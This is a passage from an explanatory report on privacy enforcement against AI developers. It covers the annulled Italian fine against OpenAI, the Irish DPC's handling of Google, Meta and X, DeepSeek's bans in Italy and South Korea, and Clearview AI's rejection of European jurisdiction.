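OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug and six days before the ban. The American company remained responsible for European users until 15 February 2024, when the Irish company took over as the provider of ChatGPT in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment the same day, which made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante had sent OpenAI its formal allegations less than three weeks earlier, on 26 January.

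There is an ordinary explanation for this. ChatGPT had grown much faster than OpenAI expected, and a company with millions of European customers needs a European office. OpenAI told the Garante that it was already working on the Irish company before the bug occurred. It also dated its new privacy policy 15 December 2023, six weeks before the Garante's allegations, though the policy took effect on 15 February 2024. The GDPR's one-stop shop is meant to give a company with an office in the EU a single lead authority.

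Another possibility is that OpenAI was choosing its regulator. It reported the bug only to the Irish authority, on 23 March 2023, a day before it had a company in Ireland. By the time the Irish company took over, the Garante had been investigating for more than ten months and had shown that it was prepared to ban the product. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* favours this explanation in its title.

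OpenAI set up its Irish company before the Italian ban, so the ban can't have been the reason. The dates don't show why OpenAI chose Ireland, or whether the Italian case affected the date of the handover. Growth and the choice of regulator may well both explain the decision, since a growing company that has to open an office somewhere in the EU would hardly overlook which authority will regulate it there.

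The Garante accepted that Ireland's DPC was now in charge, but only of ongoing violations. It referred to the DPC the question of whether ChatGPT's false statements about people breach the accuracy rule, since OpenAI was still working on the problem, and the question of whether legitimate interest can justify training on people's data. It kept five violations that it considered finished before 15 February 2024: the unreported breach, the undocumented legal basis, the poor privacy notice, the missing age checks and the botched campaign. The Garante could therefore punish OpenAI for failing to document its legal basis in time, but could not decide whether that basis was valid.

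### The €15 million fine

The Garante's decision is dated 2 November 2024, and it announced the result on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new information campaign, this time lasting six months. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) called it one of the most significant actions against the company. The fine had three parts:

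- €9 million for the undocumented legal basis, the privacy notice and the lack of age checks, which the Garante treated as linked.
- €5.68 million for failing to carry out the 2023 campaign as ordered.
- €320,000 for failing to report the breach to the Garante. OpenAI had told the Irish authority within the 72-hour limit, but without an EU office it should have told every authority whose residents were affected.

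More than a third of the fine was for mishandling one of the conditions for ChatGPT's return, and about 2% was for the breach that started the case.

The total fine was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, which the company gave as $1.03 billion. The GDPR maximum for the more serious violations, 4% of turnover, would have been about €38 million. The Garante treated the changes OpenAI had made since the ban as a mitigating factor. Most of the violations had lasted only four months, but the Garante gave this little weight because they had ended only when it stepped in.

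OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. Outsiders can't check this, because the Garante blacked out the Italian revenue figure in the published decision. The comparison is also legally weak, because the GDPR ties the maximum fine to worldwide turnover. If OpenAI's claim is accurate, it was earning less than €1 million in Italy when the ban began, so it can't have met the conditions mainly to protect that income. It presumably cared more about its Italian users and the risk that other countries would copy the ban.

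OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days. It went to court instead.

### The Rome court's annulment

In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. The Garante later removed the decision from its website, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance, annulled the decision in full.

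The judge annulled the decision on one of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case by November 2024. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens when a company acquires its first EU establishment during an investigation, so the judge relied on a non-binding but authoritative 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, pending cases pass to the new lead authority, and competence isn't fixed until there is a final decision. The Garante had properly opened its proceedings in January 2024, but it should have sent the whole file to Ireland the following month.

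The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing violations, because the board had written that the issue concerned them. The Tribunale di Roma pointed out that the board had said the issue "mainly" concerned them. Continuing violations come up more often because a company is more likely to move during a long violation, but the opinion doesn't exclude finished ones. The judge also objected that, under the Garante's approach, an authority would have to classify the violation before anyone knew whether it was entitled to decide the case, and two authorities could end up with parts of the same dispute. Other national authorities investigating OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

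The judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which lists OpenAI as its client, celebrated the result in *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) calls the ruling a procedural defeat for the Garante that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That description is about right for the fine, but in principle the DPC can use the evidence Italy collected to decide the same questions itself. It doesn't appear to have announced any decision on them.

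The ruling gives a developer under investigation in one EU country an awkward incentive to open a genuine office in another, because doing so at any point before the final decision can take the case away from the original investigators. The new authority inherits the file, but it may have other priorities, and the delay helps the company.

A judgment like this can be challenged only on points of law, in the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* reports that the Garante published a notice of the judgment. As of December 2026, the Garante isn't known to have brought a challenge.

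The lawsuit did not cover the 2023 ban. The Garante imposed that ban when OpenAI had no EU establishment, and so no lead authority to bypass. The Tribunale di Roma also noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, even when another country's authority leads. The GDPR limits these measures to three months. That is still long enough to be a serious threat to a chatbot developer, given that OpenAI agreed to most of the Garante's terms within one month.

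### The Canadian investigation

Canada's federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation of OpenAI on 4 April 2023, the day the Garante sent its first questions. The authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the investigation. The four authorities published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which is 128 pages long, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026).

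The Ontario Bar Association explains in *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation* that the four authorities examined the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in early 2023. They concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy law when it first developed the service. It had collected too much personal information, used it without proper consent and responded inadequately when people asked to see their data, according to White's *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws*.

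The investigation ended in recommendations, and OpenAI had already begun to take steps in response, according to OIPC Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, cannot impose fines under the law that covers private companies, and he also called for more modern privacy laws. The Canadian authorities took more than three years, and by then OpenAI had long since replaced both models. But they did decide, under Canadian law, whether OpenAI had been entitled to collect its training data. The Garante had passed that question to Ireland, and the Rome judge did not need to answer it.

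## Google, Meta and X before the Irish data protection authority

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became the lead authority for ChatGPT in February 2024. It already had that role for Google, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and X (formerly Twitter), which all have their European headquarters in Dublin. The DPC questioned each of them about an AI project shortly before or during its release. Google postponed a chatbot by about four weeks, and Meta delayed training a model by eleven months. X stopped using disputed posts only after the DPC went to court.

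The GDPR doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a chatbot, but large companies often tell Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) about their plans. The DPC responds with questions and recommendations. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets it influence a product's design before the company starts using people's data. The central document is often a data protection impact assessment, in which the company explains how it will use personal data, what could go wrong for people and how it will reduce the risk. The GDPR requires this assessment in advance if the risk is likely to be high.

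### Google's Bard

In late May 2023, Google told the DPC that it would release Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in the EU by mid-June, which gave the authority about three weeks' notice. On 13 June, Politico reported that the launch would not go ahead that week. The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said his office had not had "any detailed briefing nor sight of a data protection impact assessment", according to Silicon Republic.

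It isn't clear what Google had supplied by then. In its annual report for 2023, the Data Protection Commission (2024) gave a slightly different account. It said it had reviewed documents from Google and found that they lacked information and that the company's assessments didn't go far enough. Google may have sent those documents after Doyle spoke, or it may have sent something earlier that he considered too little to count.

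The DPC hasn't published its questions, but they may have resembled those in a letter from the British data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). On 15 June 2023 the ICO (2023) asked Google for any impact assessments of Bard or of PaLM 2, the language model behind it, and for answers to further questions. Bard had been available in Britain since March, so people there could keep using it while Google replied, whereas people in the EU had to wait for Bard until Google had answered the DPC.

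Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks late. According to the DPC, Google had added notices inside the product, a more prominent warning, a fuller privacy notice and educational material about the technology. The Irish Times (2023) reported that users could also opt out of Google's review of their conversations. Google promised to report to the DPC after three months.

These changes mostly gave users more information and some control over their own chats. None of them affected the personal data that Google had already used to train PaLM 2.

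### The PaLM 2 inquiry

On 12 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before it used Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2, and whether it had done so (Data Protection Commission, 2024). Google said it would "work constructively with the DPC to answer their questions" (Fortune, 2024).

The inquiry is narrow, and much of the answer should be in a few dated documents, the same kind of evidence the Italian authority relied on against OpenAI. But as of December 2026, more than two years after the inquiry opened, the DPC doesn't appear to have announced a decision. Google had already moved its chatbot to the newer Gemini models when the inquiry opened. A finding against the company could still bring a fine and guide other developers, but it would come too late to affect how Google built PaLM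 2.

Formal inquiries in Ireland often take years. In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined the company behind the dating app Tinder €11 million in an inquiry opened in January 2020. Collecting the money takes longer, because a court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. By September 2026 the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reports that Google is contesting a fine over location data. A postponed launch may well be a more pressing problem for a company than a fine it can wait years to pay.

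### Meta's training pause

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model on posts that adults in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. Training was due to begin on 26 June. The DPC raised several concerns with the company, and in early June the privacy group Noyb publicly accused Meta of planning to break the GDPR.

Meta defended the plan in a blog post on 10 June, arguing that its models needed these posts to understand regional languages, cultures and trending topics, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Pauses European GenAI Development Over Privacy Concerns*. Four days later the company announced that it would pause the plan, as the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked. It called this a "step backwards for European innovation" and complained that Europeans would have to wait even longer for useful AI products, Silicon Republic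 reported. The DPC's own announcement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), is three sentences long and doesn't explain what the authority objected to.

Regulators took about half of the eleven months to agree on the law. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to training and using AI models. The board issued it in December. Meta then revised its plan and sent the DPC new documents in February 2025. Other national authorities commented, the DPC made further recommendations, and Meta set 27 May 2025 as the new start date.

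The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed:

- It updated its notices, notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them longer to react.
- It made the form for objecting to training easier to use, and made sure that it worked inside the apps and throughout Europe.
- It told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which keeps the posts out of training.
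- It improved its measures for removing identifying details from the data, filtering the data sets and filtering what the model produces.
- It updated its risk assessments, including its case for relying on legitimate interest, the legal basis that OpenAI had also chosen in Italy.

The DPC also credits Meta with keeping the objection form open for more than a year, though that was largely a result of the pause. Meta kept the most important feature of its plan, which is to use an adult's public posts unless that person objects, so someone who misses the notice is included. A person without an account who appears in a friend's public post gets no notice.

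The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop the training. The judges refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. On a provisional review, they found that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on the posts and no equally effective way to do it that intruded less on privacy. They gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. They also rejected the association's argument that Meta was unlawfully combining data from its services.

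The changes Meta made for the DPC therefore probably also helped it in court, since a working objection form makes it easier to argue that users' rights don't outweigh the company's interest. But the ruling dealt only with the urgent application and doesn't settle whether the training is lawful.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) hasn't settled this either. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it says it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. The DPC required Meta to report on how well the safeguards work. In May 2025 it expected Meta's report in October, but the annual report, published in June 2026, says it is still due after Meta completes a training run with European data.

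### X and the High Court

X also wanted to use its users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024) explains that X switched on a setting that let it use people's posts and interactions, and that users who disagreed had to turn it off themselves. X had been using Europeans' posts since 7 May 2024, whereas Meta had held off while the DPC reviewed its plan.

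In August 2024 the DPC applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data. The DPC had to convince a judge, whereas the Italian authority had banned ChatGPT's data processing with only its president's signature. The DPC had never used the power as lead authority before, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024).

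On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). On 4 September, it made the promise permanent in an undertaking to the court, which struck out the case without having to rule on whether X had broken the law.

The undertaking covers the data from European users' posts that X was using to develop and train Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024. This data "shall be deleted and not processed", according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) makes clear that the dates refer to when X allegedly processed the data, so the undertaking can cover posts written years earlier.

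The published accounts of the undertaking mention only the data, not any model that xAI had already trained on it. This is a large gap, because deleting the text doesn't reverse the small changes that training on it made to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The surest way to remove the posts' influence is to train the model again without them, and X isn't known to have promised that. The undertaking's dates also leave open what X could do with posts it collected for training after 1 August.

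The DPC returned to the underlying question seven months later. On 11 April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train the Grok models. It is examining whether X had a legal basis, whether it told users enough, and whether it could reuse posts for a purpose other than the one for which it had collected them. X answered several rounds of questions during 2025, and the DPC was still gathering information at the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have announced a decision as of December 2026. (A separate inquiry, opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images made with Grok, as the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC launches probe into X’s Grok images* (2026) reports.)

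This inquiry could in principle lead to an order affecting the models themselves. In its December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board mentioned deleting a model as a possible remedy if a developer trained it unlawfully. Deleting a model would be drastic, and the DPC hasn't indicated that it is considering such an order.

### What the delays cost and what they won

Meta's complaint that regulators keep AI from Europeans fits Bard better than it fits Meta's own case. People in the EU waited four weeks for Bard because the DPC wanted answers. The delay was a real loss to them, but a small one. The Decoder's *Bard* notes that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot were available in the EU at the time. The DPC's questions also account for only part of the wait, because Google had left the EU out when it opened Bard to 180 countries in May, before it told the DPC about the planned June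 launch. Google could probably have avoided some of the delay by sending a full impact assessment in May.

Meta's pause applied to training data, not to a finished product. Meta did hold back its AI assistant in Europe in 2024, blaming the lack of European data, but it launched the assistant there in March 2025, two months before it was due to start training on European posts. So the posts can't have been essential, though the assistant may have been worse at smaller languages without them. Meta doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the assistant's performance with and without the posts. X's dispute with the DPC was also about training data, and it didn't force X to withdraw Grok from Europe.

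Long delays also seem to be uncommon. The DPC dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, and only a few of these led to a publicly known delay. Companies that go to the DPC early may be able to answer its questions before their launch date. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train on members' data from November, which left eight months for discussion. In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant, and it launched the tool in both the EU and the United States that July.

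These figures don't measure how many products companies withheld from Europe, or released there late, because they expected trouble. This is the best argument on Meta's side, but it's hard to test because a company that holds back a product may blame regulation when the real reason is a lack of translations or staff.

The safeguards offer some protection, but how much varies by company. Google's changes were mainly notices, which help only people who read them. Meta's filters and its removal of identifying details protect everyone whose posts it uses, including people who never saw the objection form. LinkedIn went further by reducing the amount of personal data it planned to use and the period it would cover. It also added filters for sensitive material, such as posts in trade union groups. X agreed to delete data only once it was in court. Nearly all of this comes from the DPC's account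 of its work, and the companies might have made some of the changes anyway.

The DPC also depends heavily on what companies tell it, which makes it difficult to know how well the safeguards work. Throughout one inquiry, TikTok told the authority that it didn't store European users' data on servers in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there. The DPC can ask for more than written answers. Before ChatGPT Agent launched, it had OpenAI demonstrate the system's internal workings so that staff could see the protections the company had described. Such a demonstration can show whether an agent asks the user before it completes a booking, but it would be much harder to demonstrate that a filter had removed personal details from millions of Facebook posts.

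## DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no office in the EU when its chatbot became popular in January 2025, so unlike Google, Meta and X, it had no lead authority there.

Italy's Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) wrote three days later. DeepSeek told the Garante that European law didn't apply to it, but admitted to the PIPC that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. DeepSeek's app was back in South Korean app stores by the end of April, while the Italian ban was still in force a year later.

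### Denial and a ban in Italy

The Garante asked two DeepSeek companies which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it on servers in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model. If they had scraped personal data from websites, it wanted to know how they had informed people, including those who had never used the chatbot. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to the Garante's press release, *IA* (2025).

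The companies answered the next day, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the order that followed. They wrote that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to their use of personal data. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) calls the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January, two days after sending its questions, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

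The GDPR covers a company with no EU office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU. The Garante found that DeepSeek's app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on "large-scale malicious attacks". The Garante concluded that the companies "unquestionably" offered the service in Italy.

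The conclusion was probably right, but the word was too strong. The GDPR's preamble explains that a website's being accessible from the EU isn't enough to show that a company intends to serve people there. The order mentions no Italian advertising or Italian-language version, and it criticises DeepSeek for publishing its privacy policy only in English. The best evidence came from DeepSeek, which could hardly have removed its app from the Italian stores unless it had been available there. (The facial recognition company Clearview AI had also denied that European law applied to it.)

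The Garante also found that DeepSeek's reply breached the duty to cooperate because it left the main questions unanswered, although 18 of the 20 days allowed for a reply remained. Its other findings concerned the privacy policy, the legal basis, people's rights, the security of data stored in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. It didn't fine DeepSeek, but warned that defying the ban could lead to a fine and criminal penalties.

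Unlike the temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, the DeepSeek order is "definitive", although the Garante was still investigating when it issued the order. It sets no conditions for the service's return. DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal to an Italian court and isn't known to have done so. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of regulators' reactions around the world, found the ban still in force on 29 January 2026. As of December 2026, the Garante isn't known to have lifted the ban or announced the result of its investigation.

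### What the ban could not reach

The order binds only the two DeepSeek companies and covers only their own service, which the Garante defined as the app, the website, software and related services. It doesn't require Apple or Google to keep the app out of their stores, or internet providers to block the website. DeepSeek had already removed the app. Closing the website to Italians was up to DeepSeek, and the Garante would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office.

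The order doesn't cover DeepSeek's model weights when other people run them. DeepSeek released its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and use them. A company in Milan can run one on its own servers, or pay another firm to host it, without DeepSeek handling anyone's data. Even if the Garante had ordered DeepSeek to take the weights down, other people would have kept their copies. Christakis reports in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a search for "deepseek-r1" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face returned more than 1,000 derivative models.

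This gap is smaller for privacy than it looks, because a model on a company's own servers sends no conversations to China, which removes one of the Garante's main concerns. Running the model this way also avoids DeepSeek's security failures, such as the open database that the security firm Wiz found in January 2025, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret keys. A firm that hosts the model for Italian customers has its own duties under the GDPR, and the Garante can question it directly.

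But if DeepSeek trained on scraped personal details, which the Garante had asked about, every copy of the weights may contain traces of them.

Copies of the model also have its security weaknesses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and tried 17 known techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, called jailbreaking. Christakis reports that DeepSeek's models complied with 94–100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5–12% for American models.

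Christakis and Raj argue that regulators failed to slow DeepSeek's growth worldwide, noting that downloads of its models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. This figure is weak evidence about the bans because it covers downloads of weights, which the data protection authorities had not restricted. They also cite Microsoft's finding that few people use DeepSeek in Europe and North America, but Microsoft is a competitor, and the low use may be due to the many other chatbots available there. Comparing the chatbot's use in Italy with its use in a similar country without a ban would be more informative, but the study doesn't do this.

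### Admission and return in South Korea

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea on 15 January 2025. It had no representative there, so the PIPC emailed its questions to the company on 31 January. A week later the PIPC urged people to use the chatbot with caution. The PIPC was also seeking DeepSeek's cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*.

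DeepSeek named a local agent on 10 February. The Asia Business Daily reported that it then acknowledged its consideration of Korean privacy law had been "somewhat insufficient" when it launched worldwide, and offered to cooperate. Christakis and Raj date this admission to 31 January, but they give the same date for the PIPC's first letter, so the newspaper's later date is more plausible. The date matters because by mid-February DeepSeek had already had two weeks to see the result of its denial in Italy.

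The PIPC had found that DeepSeek was sending user data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The PIPC expected the problems to take a long time to fix and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app until then. DeepSeek agreed, and the app disappeared from South Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The PIPC said a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined", according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*.

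The Korea Times (2025) reported the PIPC's view that this seemed to be the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service. That is doubtful, since DeepSeek had removed its app from the Italian stores before the Garante ordered anything. In both countries, DeepSeek first removed the app and left the website open to existing users. In Italy it also claimed that the law did not apply, while in South Korea it was preparing to comply.

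The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. By then DeepSeek had already fixed several of the problems, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) describes:

| What the PIPC found | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek sent personal data to four companies in China and the United States without telling users or getting their consent | Gave the PIPC documents on the transfers |
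| It sent users' full prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance | Stopped sending them on 10 April |
| It trained its models on prompts and gave users no way to refuse | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Its privacy policy was only in Chinese and English and lacked details that Korean law requires | Submitted a new policy on 28 March and promised a Korean version |
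| It had no safeguards for the data of children under 14 | Added an age check |
| Its policy allowed it to record users' typing patterns | Removed the clause and told the PIPC that it had never collected such data |

The transfer of prompts was probably the most serious finding, because people may type medical or financial details into a chatbot. DeepSeek argued that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance, and said it needed the transfers for security and to improve the interface. The PIPC replied that neither purpose required the full prompts.

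South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred, secure a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its policy in Korean. *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025) reports that DeepSeek could refuse, but that the PIPC warned it might then open a formal investigation. If DeepSeek accepted within 10 days, the recommendations would have the same force as a binding order, and the company would have to report on its progress within 60 days.

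The app returned on 28 April, about ten weeks after the suspension. The Sun reported that users could now refuse the transfer of their data to several companies in China and the United States. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the recommendations, but The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* lists the case as concluded in November 2025. Outsiders can't check whether DeepSeek deleted the prompts, so they have to rely on the PIPC's follow-up reviews.

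The PIPC did not try to restrict the model weights. In March 2025 its chair, Ko Hak-soo, told reporters that companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged", as long as the authorities watched for security problems, according to The Asia Business Daily.

### Later tests in Europe

Other European authorities took up the case in early 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission sent DeepSeek questions the day after the Garante did, but no result is public. Croatia's authority asked for information, and France's announced it would question the company. Consumer groups complained in Belgium, Portugal and Spain. Luxembourg's and Lithuania's authorities advised people not to enter personal data, or at least to be very careful. In February the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover enforcement against AI companies more generally.

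The Greek authority got the quickest result. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, which the GDPR requires of most foreign companies that serve people there. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek named a firm in Vienna a week later and that the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. This was almost four months after the Italian ban. The appointment is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's claim that the GDPR didn't apply to it. It cost little and didn't change how DeepSeek handled anyone's data.

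The Berlin authority asked for much more. On 6 May it told DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German stores, stop transferring data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025). On 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The authority had better evidence than the Garante that DeepSeek was targeting local users, because the app had a German description in both stores and worked in German.

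Apple and Google had to review the notices but didn't have to remove the DeepSeek app. Both declined to remove it, and it was still in their German stores in January 2026.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises two objections by Théodore Christakis, a law professor and co-author of the study. The first is that the Berlin authority used the wrong tool, because a notice leaves Apple and Google to settle a difficult legal dispute, whereas an order under Article 9 of the DSA would have been binding and open to appeal. This seems right, and the companies' refusal illustrates the problem.

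The other objection is that DeepSeek may not have "transferred" data in the legal sense. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from people in the EU isn't making a transfer, so the GDPR's transfer rules don't apply. This is a good answer to part of the complaint. But the Berlin authority also wrote that DeepSeek passes data to other companies in China, and the PIPC had found it sending Korean users' prompts to Volcano Engine. Such sharing could still count as a transfer.

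DeepSeek cooperated more with a different Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case about whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek reportedly settled the case by committing to clearer warnings. The settlement does not affect the Garante's ban, but it suggests DeepSeek was willing to negotiate in a country where it had said it did not operate.

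### Why the answers differed

Both regulators began by sending DeepSeek questions, so their tone can't explain its first replies. The Garante had not yet threatened a ban when DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it. The regulators' later steps may have mattered more. The PIPC gave DeepSeek a list of changes to make and a way back into the app stores, while the Garante's order offered neither. But the Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions in 2023 only after OpenAI offered to meet, and DeepSeek isn't known to have made a similar offer.

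Timing probably explains more of the contrast between Italy and South Korea. The Garante's questions arrived the day after DeepSeek's success wiped about $589 billion off the value of the chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees, and by its own account it was under cyberattack. It answered within a day, so it can't have had much time for legal advice. By mid-February it had seen the Italian ban and many further inquiries. On 14 February, the day before it suspended the Korean app, it published a new privacy policy with a section for European users. DeepSeek was therefore becoming more cooperative in Europe too, and some of the contrast may reflect a change of approach over two weeks.

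That doesn't explain why the Italian ban lasted. Christakis and Raj suggest that DeepSeek had more to fear from the PIPC, which, in a case about the payment service Kakao Pay, had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. But the Garante was also known for being tough, and it had announced OpenAI's fine less than six weeks before it wrote to DeepSeek.

They also suggest that South Korea was a more valuable market than any single European country, and that this was perhaps the most important reason. They give no figures for DeepSeek's users or revenue in either country, and the chatbot is free. South Korea also has fewer people than Italy. DeepSeek may have had commercial reasons to prefer South Korea, but this is a guess.

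The difficulty of complying better explains the lasting difference. DeepSeek could return to South Korea after it changed its policy, added an opt-out and an age check, and stopped sending prompts to Volcano Engine. None of the published conditions required it to store Koreans' data outside China. The Garante, however, treated storage in China as a security violation. The Berlin authority wanted proof that data there had protection equivalent to the EU's. That would be hard for any Chinese company to supply because, as the authority noted, the Chinese state has extensive rights of access. DeepSeek might have to store Europeans' data elsewhere to satisfy either authority, and Christakis notes that it hasn't offered to.

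DeepSeek has made easier changes in Europe. Christakis and Raj wrote that its European users had no clear way to opt out of training, but Christakis's later article quotes a policy that gives them this right. DeepSeek also reportedly promised the Italian competition authority clearer warnings about invented facts, which would take very little effort to add.

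## Clearview AI's refusal to accept European jurisdiction

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has maintained for years that European privacy law doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek told Italy the same, but soon began to cooperate elsewhere in Europe. Between 2022 and 2024, five European authorities fined Clearview a total of about €105 million, and it isn't known to have paid any of it.

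### How the face search works

Clearview sells police forces and security agencies a search engine for faces. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a British judgment, describes how the service works. Automated programs called crawlers copy photos from public web pages, along with the page's address, any caption and, for social media, the name on the profile. Software converts each face into a long list of numbers and stores similar faces close together. A police officer uploads a photo of an unknown person and gets back up to 120 photos of similar faces, each with a link to its source page. A green or amber circle shows how close each match is, and the officer decides whether the photos show the same person.

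The crawlers that collect photos for Clearview don't get past passwords. Clearview's own crawler also follows websites' instructions to keep crawlers out, but the company's contractors use crawlers that ignore them. Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and more than 60 billion by March 2026, according to Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026).

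Clearview has no office in the EU or Britain and says it has no customers there. It therefore maintains that it has no obligations to European regulators, however many European faces are in its database. British users did run 721 searches in a trial between June 2019 and March 2020, but when Britain fined Clearview in 2022, its customers were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

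### The dispute over Article 3(2)

Italy claimed jurisdiction over DeepSeek because the company offered a service to people in Italy. Clearview offers no service to Europeans, so regulators rely on the other part of Article 3(2) of the GDPR. It covers a company with no EU office if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring what people in the EU do there. Britain kept the same rule in the UK GDPR, its own version of the law, after it left the EU.

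The regulators argue that someone's photos from different years and websites can together reveal where they work, who their friends are and how they spend their time. They conclude that a tool that finds all these photos from one picture is used for monitoring, wherever the company running it is based.

Clearview answers that copying and sorting photos isn't monitoring, because nobody at the company is watching anyone. It argues that if its customers monitor people, the rule should apply to them and not to their supplier. It also argues that the rule can't apply to those customers, because they are foreign governments and contractors doing police and security work, which European law has no authority to regulate.

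### The British case

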